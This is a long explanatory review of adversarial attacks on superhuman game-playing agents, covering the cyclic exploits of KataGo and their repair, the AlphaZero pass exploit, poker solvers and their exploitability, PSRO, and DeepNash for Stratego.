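The strength of the agent in the 2020 paper was uncertain. Its network won every game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go, but Wang and colleagues conclude from this only that it was at least as good as a strong amateur. In 2022 the DeepMind team reported results against a copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the exploiter won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move.

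The AlphaZero copy's strength is uncertain because it never played KataGo or any human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits by comparing it with GNU Go, Pachi and the champion Lee Sedol through chains of earlier matches. Their estimates range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman, depending on the comparison. The attack therefore supports the finding that strong self-play agents are exploitable, but it is weaker evidence than the KataGo result that superhuman ones are.

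The 2020 exploit looks much more like the pass attack than the cyclic one. Timbers and colleagues describe an exploiter that keeps playing until the board is almost full. Both players then pass, and AlphaZero loses a game it had predicted it would win. They say human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero. Their best guess is that AlphaZero had seen similar boards only at the very start of training and had since forgotten that passing there would lose.

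They also explain why search didn't help. AlphaZero's policy network gave passing a very low probability, so the search didn't explore it until the end of the game. When it did, the value network rated the pass as a certain win, and most of the search's visits went to that move. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a certain win, but the program still passed because the move had already received so many visits.

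Both teams thus found a program that misjudged when it was safe to pass, though KataGo passed with large areas still unsettled and AlphaZero passed on a nearly full board. The 2022 exploit may also have relied on a different weakness, because it beat a different program. The 2020 description doesn't involve capturing a ring, so we can't count the AlphaZero result as independent confirmation of the cyclic weakness.

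The evidence also doesn't show that AlphaZero lacks the cyclic weakness. An adversary has little reason to look for another way to win once it has found one. The cyclic attack on KataGo emerged only after the researchers had blocked the pass attack, and an adversary trained against a patched AlphaZero might well have found the cyclic attack too.

### Whether KataGo still counts as superhuman

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally had a bolder title, with the claim that Go had been "un-solved". Readers objected that Go had never been solved, since a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known. The author changed the title but kept the argument that a program can't be superhuman if strong human players beat it.

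One commenter thought this gave the humans too much credit, because the idea came from an algorithm that had used a lot of computation and unlimited access to KataGo. If someone ran millions of games against a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and found a trick that beat him, it would be debatable whether they had really outplayed him.

The author answered that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and we still say the player won. Nobody can memorise every line, so the player has to understand the idea and apply it to new positions. He also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit. An adversary trained against Carlsen would presumably find one, but only another grandmaster could exploit it.

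This last point seems to be the strongest part of his case. A player that beats every professional but loses 97% of its games to a novice has no obvious human counterpart. A loss to Pelrine alone would not be strange, since human champions also lose to prepared opponents.

However, Wang and colleagues estimate that in ordinary play, KataGo with 512 visits per move would have a rating of about 4,500, at a time when the top human had 3,845. Under the usual formula, a gap that size means winning about 98% of games. The estimate starts from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against leading professionals and links it to KataGo through matches between programs. Each link assumes that results are transitive, and the cyclic attack violates that assumption. But the professionals in those matches weren't using the attack, so the estimate is still reasonable for players who don't know about it.

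## Did more search or training against the attacks close the gap?

More search made KataGo harder to beat, and so did training against the attacks, but neither stopped new attacks from working. The cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a ring of KataGo's stones, still wins most games even when KataGo searches so much that each move takes more than an hour. Training on rings protects KataGo from the adversaries that produced them, but adversaries retrained afterward have won with slightly different rings.

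### More search

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with more search, and the adversary won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. The adversary used only 600 visits and had never trained against an opponent using more than 131,072.

With 50 games, the 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 91% at one million visits and about 58% to 84% at ten million. Both intervals lie below 97.3%, so a large amount of search helps, but they overlap too much to tell whether going from one million visits to ten million made any difference. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers split the larger search across 1,024 parallel threads, compared with 10 for the smaller one. More threads tend to weaken a program at a given number of visits, so the 72% may understate how much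 ten million visits can help.

The improvement takes a lot of computation in any case. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as many as 4,096, and takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Look-ahead can miss the capture if the value network rates the ring as safe in every position before it, because the estimate then falls only when a simulation reaches the capture itself. Suppose that after KataGo's last chance to save the ring, the capture takes seven moves, four by the adversary and three by KataGo. Suppose also that KataGo's replies are forced and its policy network gives each of the adversary's moves a probability of 5%. If visits followed those probabilities, only about 1 simulation in 160,000 would reach the capture, compared with 1 in 400 for a three-move capture with two moves by the adversary. A real search shifts visits towards moves that appear to work, but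 here the adversary's moves don't appear to work until the last one.

The adversary seems to have learned to use this. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that an earlier version won against KataGo with modest search and 25 that the final version won against KataGo with ten million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture was 6.4 in the first group and 8.4 in the second. If the true averages were equal, a gap this large would occur about 1.4% of the time.

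They also tested search on fixed positions, because full games can exaggerate its benefit. When KataGo searches more, the adversary's model of it becomes less accurate, and KataGo might also just form fewer rings. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, picked ten positions from games KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each at KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000.

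KataGo did much worse in positions from games it had lost with one million visits. The researchers gave it one billion visits in five of these positions, and it still chose a losing move every time. These are hard cases because they were picked from losses. But a billion visits is roughly a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments, so faster hardware is unlikely to solve the problem soon.

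### Adding rings to KataGo's training

From December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's developer, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. He chose these positions by hand from the adversary's games and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Almost all the other games remained ordinary self-play, to preserve KataGo's general strength. The share of games started from such positions later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

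The old attack became less effective over the next few months. Against a KataGo network from May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo had 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the repaired networks, which took another 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. Because the second sample is so small, the true rate there could plausibly be between 7% and 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but in a sample game the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

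The retrained adversary was also more specialised. Its win rate against the original, unrepaired KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so it had partly lost the old attack in learning the new one.

The repair did increase the compute needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues guessed from the adversary's rate of improvement that it would need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games at 4,096 visits. About 1,200 GPU-days had been enough to win 94% against the unrepaired network. They thought much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical.

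### Longer training and nine rounds of attack

Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more thorough repair would work. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on the added positions for longer, and ran nine rounds of attack and defence of their own. The table gives their main results and, for comparison, the two earlier attacks. Every adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Share of the victim's training |
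|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no repair | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023, added positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023, added positions | gift | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 6% |
| December 2023, added positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024, added positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
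| Nine rounds of training | cyclic, from the last round | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | fresh cyclic | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 1,401 | 5% |

The training totals include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. Tseng and colleagues also use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack's share is 10% here rather than 14%.

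The researchers found the gift attack while looking for an alternative to the cyclic attack. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The new adversary sets up a position in which KataGo unnecessarily lets it capture two stones, and KataGo then needs to capture one back. The superko rule forbids that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

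This mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. Giving up the two stones would not have helped even without the rule, and a human player would connect them to safety. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, although the researchers estimate that 64 are enough to make this network superhuman. The attack lost much of its effect when KataGo searched more.

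In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against KataGo at 512 visits, down from a 91% win rate, and the cyclic adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which made larger, more oblong rings and won 56% of games even when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Training it took 9% as much computation as training KataGo, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

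The nine-round programme used attacks much more heavily. It began with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo's win rate levelled off, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version.

In the experiment, each new version of KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary as well as the latest one when it used at least 16 visits, probably because its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. A commenter in a forum discussion of the cyclic attack had predicted that KataGo might instead learn to avoid rings in one corner, then forget that lesson while learning to avoid them in another corner after the adversary moved there.

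However, learning to stop the old attacks was not enough to stop new ones. The adversary from the last round won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, using 26% as much training computation. It put a small diamond of stones inside the ring, where the adversaries from the two preceding rounds had put kos, which are standoffs where the players take turns capturing a single stone. A human player can defend against all of these variations in the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring first. Learning to handle one kind of ring evidently did not reliably help KataGo handle the next.

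The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of games against the final version, which the researchers estimate was still clearly superhuman.

### How much harder the attacks became

Defending against a known attack takes little compute compared with finding one. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's training against the adversaries took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo's official training also adapted faster to the positions added in February 2024 than it had to the first rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. But someone has to find those attacks first, so the compute needed to find them also limits the defender.

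The fresh cyclic attack in the last row of the table is the best evidence of progress. Tseng and colleagues trained this adversary without using the intermediate versions of KataGo as opponents. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. A second adversary, trained further from the finished original adversary, fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. Its training took 9% as much computation as the victim's. By contrast, the original attack on the unrepaired network hardly weakened at 4,096 visits. Training against attacks seems to have made search a much better defence, at least against these two adversaries.

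The adversary had 600 visits in the 512-visit results, but winning did not depend on searching more than the victim. With their search cut to 64 visits, these two adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games against victims with 512.

The drop to 4% doesn't prove that the final KataGo is safe at high search, because the adversary from the last round beat the same network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The fresh adversary may also have got stuck during training. The original adversary overcame KataGo's search only late in its training, and the fresh adversary's training curve doesn't show whether it would eventually have done the same.

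The compute needed for a successful attack has risen, but unevenly. The last-round adversary needed more than three times as much training as the original, and it won less often. But the adversary that won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits needed only 293 GPU-days of training beyond the adversary it started from. The attack on the May 2023 network had needed 1,155 extra GPU-days to reach 47%, even though that network had trained much less on rings. The estimate of 10,000 GPU-days for a 90% win rate therefore looks too high. The compute an attack needs depends heavily on where the adversary starts and how its training progresses, so each result gives only an upper limit on the compute needed to beat that network.

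Tseng and colleagues suggest also measuring progress by comparing how quickly extra search helps KataGo against an adversary with how quickly it helps against a copy of itself. Search helped fairly quickly against the gift adversary and the fresh cyclic adversary, but KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy. None of the repaired networks reached the standard of an ordinary human player, who would avoid these blunders almost every time.

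### Why rings cause trouble

David Wu has proposed an explanation based on how KataGo's neural network processes the board. The network is convolutional, which means it applies small filters to each point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travels only one step at a time and needs many steps to cross a large group.

To judge whether a group is in danger, the network must estimate how many liberties it has. Wu suggests that the network learns to add them up by passing counts from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty and receives a count of three from the east, it passes a count of four to the west. This works when the group branches like a tree, because no count can return to where it began. In a ring, a count can travel all the way round and be added again. The network might then count six or nine liberties in a ring that has only three, and rate the group as safe when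 it is about to be captured.

A network could learn a more complicated rule that avoids double-counting, but ordinary self-play rarely produces the positions that would teach it. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in question arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. The network handles small rings correctly because they are common and take only a few steps to recognise. He was more than 70% confident that the weakness came mainly from a local method of counting combined with too few examples.

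Some of the evidence fits this well. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the true state of the game but strongly affected a few of the network's internal signals. Training on rings changed the same signals in a similar way. These results locate part of the problem inside the network, but they don't show that the signals represent liberty counts.

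Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer rather than step by step. The program learned from self-play and, with a lot of search, reached roughly the level of the best human players. It also won two of three games against professionals.

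Despite the transformer's different architecture, a retrained cyclic adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The attack took 4.7 times as much training computation as the transformer, counting the original adversary it started from. The additional training alone took about 73% as much as the transformer's, so this result does not show that transformers can be attacked with little computation. But the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, already won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, and it is far too weak to do that by playing good Go.

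The transformer result rules out convolution as a necessary cause of the weakness. Wu could still be right about how KataGo counts liberties, because different networks can fail on the same positions for different reasons. He had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. A transformer can in principle process the whole ring at once, but it still has to learn to evaluate rings, and ordinary self-play gives it as few examples as it gives a convolutional network.

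Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a deeper transformer might learn to judge rings correctly, since theirs had only 16 layers and much less training than KataGo. But a shallow network should find rings easier on a small board, and theirs was still highly vulnerable on 13×13. It also misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11×11 board. More training didn't seem to help, as the vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking.

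The shortage of examples is the part of Wu's explanation that holds up best, but it needs qualification. After nine rounds in which 18% of its training games were against a cyclic adversary, KataGo had trained on a great many rings and still lost to new ones. Those examples may have lacked variety, because each adversary tends to repeat its own kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, but they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

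### Hybrid networks and newer versions of KataGo

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two architectures in a network called ResTNet. It alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, so it can recognise local patterns and also connect distant parts of the board. The paper compares ResTNet with a purely convolutional network that has the same number of blocks, both trained on a million games between strong human players.

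The researchers took 24 games in which the original cyclic adversary had beaten KataGo, and had each network play on from positions where a ring was already on the board. In 720 games, the adversary beat the convolutional network 70.4% of the time and ResTNet only 23.9% of the time. ResTNet was also better at predicting which player would eventually own the stones in the ring. These are large improvements, but the games began from only 24 positions, so the results are less certain than they would be from 720 independent games.

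The convolutional network had learned from human games but still lost most of these positions. This suggests that a network can misjudge rings without any self-play, presumably because rings are rare in human games too. However, both networks were small, and a weak player might lose some of these positions without misjudging the rings.

Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, so their experiment leaves out the hardest part of the test. KataGo's repaired networks had also done well against the original adversary, but then lost to retrained ones. ResTNet may be more robust, or a slightly different attack may be enough to beat it.

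The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture, which the researchers did not test because their attack software would have needed substantial changes. Their results therefore don't show how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026. Finding out would require training new adversaries against a current network at high search, because a repaired network's success against old adversaries has been a poor guide to how it handles new ones.

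## Can a superhuman agent be free of exploitable weaknesses?

A superhuman agent can be almost free of exploitable weaknesses in at least one game that people play seriously. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) presented a strategy for a two-player form of poker that even a perfect opponent could hardly beat. They computed it with a form of self-play, so self-play alone does not force an agent to keep a serious weakness. How far this result applies to Go depends on how they found and checked the strategy.

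The game is heads-up limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear over four betting rounds, and the rules fix the size of every bet. The players can't see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to include bluffs and randomized choices.

### Learning from regret

The method belongs to a family called counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. A player's regret for an action is how much more they would have won by choosing it every time. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player opens with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The player then chooses among actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so the next move is paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. After each round, the player adds the new regrets to the running totals.

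If both players follow this rule, their average regret shrinks towards zero. Neither could then have gained much by using any single strategy throughout against the other's average play, which is almost the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Each player's average strategy therefore approaches an equilibrium, much as in fictitious play.

Poker has far too many complete strategies to keep a total for each one. Even Leduc poker, a toy game with 288 decision points, has over 10^86 strategies that involve no randomness. CFR instead keeps totals for the actions at each decision point, which is defined by the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It gives more weight to situations that the deal and the opponent's play make likely. If the regrets at all the decision points are small, the regret for the whole strategy is small too.

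Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in an extended version of the same paper, explain the variant they used, CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. Suppose an action's total has fallen to −100 and then starts to rise by 1 on each pass through the game. Ordinary CFR would not use the action for another 100 passes, while CFR+ would start using it after the first. CFR+ also works through the entire game on every pass, whereas most versions of CFR sample only parts of it. The researchers ran 1,579 passes on 200 machines, which took 68.5 days and 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

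### Checking the solution

The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand, just under a thousandth of the big blind, the unit of stakes. Bowling and colleagues based their target on someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Even if this person always made the best possible reply to Cepheus, the program would still have a better than 1-in-20 chance of finishing ahead by luck. The researchers therefore call the game "essentially" solved.

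Some strategy still beats Cepheus on average, so the first reading of "must" is strictly true, but the margin is too small to matter. The figure also rules out a serious blind spot. If an opponent could win 10 big blinds whenever Cepheus made a particular misjudgement, and broke even otherwise, the opponent could cause that misjudgement at most once in about 10,000 hands.

Cepheus plays the strategy from the final pass, although the standard theory of CFR guarantees only that the average over all passes becomes safe. The researchers also computed an average, but discarded it when they measured it and found it more exploitable. The original proof for CFR+ also had a flaw. According to *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018), it used a theorem that doesn't cover players who update in turn, as they do in CFR+. The paper gives a new proof of the original bound. Neither problem affects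 the 0.986 figure, because Bowling and colleagues calculated it directly from the finished strategy.

It is a little harder to establish whether Cepheus is superhuman. Thousands of people played it online, and it beat the best fifth of those with enough games to rank by 87 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Professionals commonly hope to win 50 mbb per hand from a weaker player. We don't know how good the online players were, but an earlier program called Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, and Cepheus beats Polaris. More importantly, no human could expect to win more than about 1 mbb per hand from Cepheus, whatever strategy they used.

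The earlier programs show how poorly ordinary results predict exploitability. The table gives Bowling and colleagues' figures, in mbb per hand:

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
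| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris was exploitable for 235 mbb per hand in the year it beat the professionals. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, which plays almost perfectly, but was nearly twice as exploitable. Matches against a near-perfect opponent can therefore miss a large weakness, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to target the other player's mistakes.

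### Why nobody can do this for Go

Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, few enough for a computer to search the whole game for the best reply to a stored strategy, using shortcuts developed in 2011. Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. A computer that could check all of limit hold'em in a billionth of a second would need about 10^139 years to check Go at the same rate, even without running KataGo's neural network in every position.

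A game's size also affects whether training can cover every position. CFR+ visits every decision point on every pass and stores separate numbers for each, so it corrects its play even in situations that good players would never reach. KataGo has to generalise from a tiny fraction of Go positions, and the cyclic attack exploits a failure of that generalisation. Poker is therefore a counterexample to the claim that all self-play agents must have serious weaknesses, but not to the narrower claim that agents must have them in games too large to cover.

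### Strong poker programs with large weaknesses

No-limit hold'em is closer to Go in this respect. Players can bet any number of their chips, so the game has over 10^160 decision points. Around 2016, the best competition programs solved a simplified game instead. They grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, ran a version of CFR on the result, and translated the solution back to the full game.

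Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple attack, called local best response, on no-limit poker programs. The attacker starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, the attacker checks how often the program would have acted that way with each hand and updates the probabilities. It then chooses the bet with the highest expected return, assuming that nobody will bet again.

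For example, suppose there are 10 chips in the pot and the attacker is considering a bet of 10. The program would fold half the time. If it called, the attacker would win 45% of the time. The bet is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.75 chips

If the attacker's overall chance of winning is 55%, checking is worth only 5.5, so it bets.

Lisý and Bowling tried this on four programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Each program lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand to the attack. A player who folds every hand loses only 750 mbb per hand, so these programs would have done much better against a worst-case opponent by always folding. Yet fewer than 24 mbb per hand had separated the top three in the competition.

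The attack needs no training, and a modest computer cluster can run it. It needs more access than an adversary in Go, because it relies on information about what the program would do with every possible hand. But the second reading seems clearly true for these programs, since their weaknesses were large and took little computation to find. The programs are weaker evidence about superhuman play, because Lisý and Bowling compare them with one another and not with people.

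Even this attack could miss a weakness. It won only 619 mbb per hand from one program when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start of a hand, but 5,062 when it had to wait until the last two betting rounds, because it no longer committed its chips too early. Against a program that distinguished every hand but was built with only a few bet sizes, it lost 536 mbb per hand when it used the same sizes and won 2,403 when it could use others.

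Most of the weakness came from grouping different hands together, so using smaller groups should reduce it. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) measured this in a smaller version of no-limit hold'em. One method that recalculates the later part of a hand was exploitable for 14.68 mbb per hand with 200 groups and 0.55 mbb per hand with 30,000.

*DeepStack* (2017) instead describes a no-limit program that recalculates its strategy as it plays, using estimated values for the later parts of the hand. The paper proves that its exploitability is at most

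(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε

Here d is the number of times the program recalculates, T is the number of CFR passes each time, ε is the error in the estimated values, and k and j are constants for the game. More computation shrinks the first term but not the second. The guarantee is weak unless the estimates are accurate wherever the program uses them, not just on average. A comparable theorem for Go would guarantee little if the value network were excellent in ordinary positions but badly wrong about rings.

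### What intractability proves

The usual argument that superhuman agents must retain exploitable blind spots is that nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so a practical program will make mistakes that some opponent can presumably exploit. This is a good reason to accept the first reading, that a winning strategy exists, but each step needs care.

Many errors don't matter. If only the winner counts, a move that wins by 5 points is as good as one that wins by 20. An error is also harmless if it would occur only in a position that no opponent can make the program enter. Other errors only give back what the opponent had already given away. Suppose perfect play wins for Black and the program has White. If Black blunders into a losing position and the program then blunders too and loses, it has done no worse than perfect play guaranteed.

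An error raises exploitability only if it gives up a result that the program could have secured from the start, in a line of play that the opponent can bring about. A Go program almost certainly makes such an error somewhere. But the difficulty of computing perfect play does not prove that it does, since a program could in principle play correctly without anyone being able to verify it.

The second reading requires much more. If an opponent has 200 choices on each of 100 turns against a program with fixed replies, the game can go about 10^230 ways. If the program loses in only one of every 10^20 of these lines, the opponent still has about 10^210 winning lines. Yet someone trying lines at random would need about 10^20 games to find one, nearly two trillion times as many as KataGo played in training.

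Real attacks can do far better than random search, but only if the program's errors have something in common. The cyclic adversary could build on its early successes because KataGo misjudged a whole class of rings. If a program's errors were unrelated, learning to exploit one would barely help an attacker find the next. Whether a trained network's errors form large classes has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the size of the game tree.

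We can learn even less about repairs from intractability. Some winning strategy probably remains after each repair, but each repair could make it ten times harder to find. In Go, new adversaries kept beating the repaired networks, which is evidence for the third reading in those cases. The argument from intractability would have been just as true if the first repair had made attacks impractical.

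### Chess and the value of a draw

Chess is also too complex to calculate completely, but an engine has more room for harmless errors because a small advantage is often not enough to win. Most experts believe that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, an engine that always holds the draw has an exploitability of zero. It can choose second-best moves and even fail to win won positions, provided it never turns a drawn position into a lost one.

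Go has no such margin for error, because the half point in White's compensation turns even the smallest advantage into a win. Mistakes may therefore be harder to exploit in chess than in Go, even if an engine makes just as many. A chess engine would still be vulnerable to some attacks, since a single serious enough error can turn a draw into a loss.

No published attack on a leading chess engine seems to compare with the cyclic attack, which is weak evidence that none is possible. The closest experiment is probably Timbers and colleagues' attack on a chess agent, which mostly failed, perhaps because the adversary got stuck in training. A better test would start the adversary against weaker versions of a top engine, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, and count draws as failures to exploit the engine.

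### Looking for weaknesses during training

If ordinary self-play misses weaknesses because its copies share them, an obvious response is to train against opponents that look for those weaknesses. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It keeps a growing collection of policies and a table of how they score against one another. In each round, it computes a mixture of policies from the table, such as an equilibrium, uses reinforcement learning to train a best response to that mixture, and adds the new policy to the collection.

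In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the collection starts with only rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so scissors is added next. With all three in the collection, the equilibrium is an even mixture, and no new policy can gain anything against it. A learner that always played the best response to its latest copy would have gone back to rock after scissors.

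Each round of PSRO trains a new policy to beat the current mixture, so the new policy's winnings give a lower bound on the mixture's exploitability. But in a large game, an approximate best response can miss a weakness for the same reasons any other adversary can. The collection of policies can also become impractically large. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that representing an optimal strategy this way might take a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of situations in the game.

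AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, used a related approach, training a league of agents at the same time. Some of these agents, called exploiters, were trained to beat the main agents rather than to play well in general. They resembled adversaries, except that the agents they targeted kept learning. Perolat and colleagues note that AlphaStar beat top human players, and that it also trained on expert data, so its training wasn't pure self-play. Wins against people and the league's own exploiters don't measure how a frozen AlphaStar would do against a new adversary that could train against it for as long as necessary.

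In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training an agent against a group of opponents makes it less exploitable, though only in two small games. The opponents differed only in their random starting parameters. Training alternated between improving the opponents against a frozen main agent and improving the main agent against frozen opponents. Czempin and Gleave then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it.

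One of the games was a zero-sum version of the laser-tag game that Lanctot and colleagues had used. After 25 million timesteps of self-play, an agent lost on average to adversaries that had trained for less than 15 million. When the agent trained against a group of 80 opponents instead, an adversary needed almost twice as long to start beating it on average. The self-play agents varied a lot in how exploitable they were, and some were hard to exploit even though they had no special defence.

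This improvement took 81 times as many timesteps as self-play, because each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the main agent. The adversary's training, as a share of the victim's, therefore fell from nearly 60% to about 1.5%. The defense helps if the aim is to increase the absolute amount of training an attack needs, but it is much worse than self-play if the aim is to increase that amount relative to the defender's own training. With longer training, adversaries also eventually beat the defended agents on average, whereas their average results against the self-play agents got worse.

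In the other game, one player tries to reach a target while the other tries to work out which of two landmarks it is. The first attack failed, but the attack succeeded once the researchers let the players send each other any of 50 possible messages. These messages had no effect on the rules or the score, so a perfect player could ignore them. In this game, training against just two opponents made the agent much harder to exploit, and using as many as 16 brought no clear further benefit. The adversary now had to train at least as long as the main agent to get ahead.

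Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game has rather than on the size of its state space. If so, the approach might be feasible in some large games. The number needed for Go is hard to guess because KataGo failed to recognise so many variations on the ring.

### Steering self-play towards equilibrium

DeepNash, the Stratego program that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind, instead changes the learning rule so that self-play should settle at an equilibrium rather than circle around it. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights, so playing well requires unpredictability.

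DeepNash's method, regularised Nash dynamics, repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy, and change the rewards so that a player pays a penalty for moving away from it.
2. Train both players in this modified game until they settle down. The penalty damps the cycles, so they do settle.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference, and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. They start with a reference policy in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. In the first modified game, the player who wants a match settles at 89.6% heads and the other at 26.3%. Continuing the calculation gives about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%, and by the fourth round both are within one percentage point of 50%.

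The method provably converges in small games. In Stratego, DeepNash approximates it with a neural network, and we can't use the proof to determine how close the result is to equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as robust against opponents that try to exploit it, and they support this claim with match results. They also say that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego. DeepNash's low exploitability is therefore inferred from the theory and the matches, not measured as it was for Cepheus.

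The researchers did find and repair one weakness in DeepNash. The network gave every legal move at least a small probability, even terrible ones, so a patient opponent could keep its pieces safe, make neutral moves, and wait for DeepNash to blunder. The researchers then trained and ran DeepNash with its least likely moves removed. The original flaw could lose DeepNash a game but was easy to understand and apparently easy to fix, so the second reading can be true of a weakness when the third is false.

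DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on a website in 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give several reasons to treat this record as weak evidence of its strength. The strongest players had mostly left the site, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses special to programs or to expect the same trick to work again. DeepNash was strong but not superhuman. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

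### Newer agents

Sokota and colleagues' own Stratego program, Ataraxos, has a much better claim to be superhuman. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him. The match lasted three weeks, so he had time to prepare between games, and he earned an extra $100 for each win.

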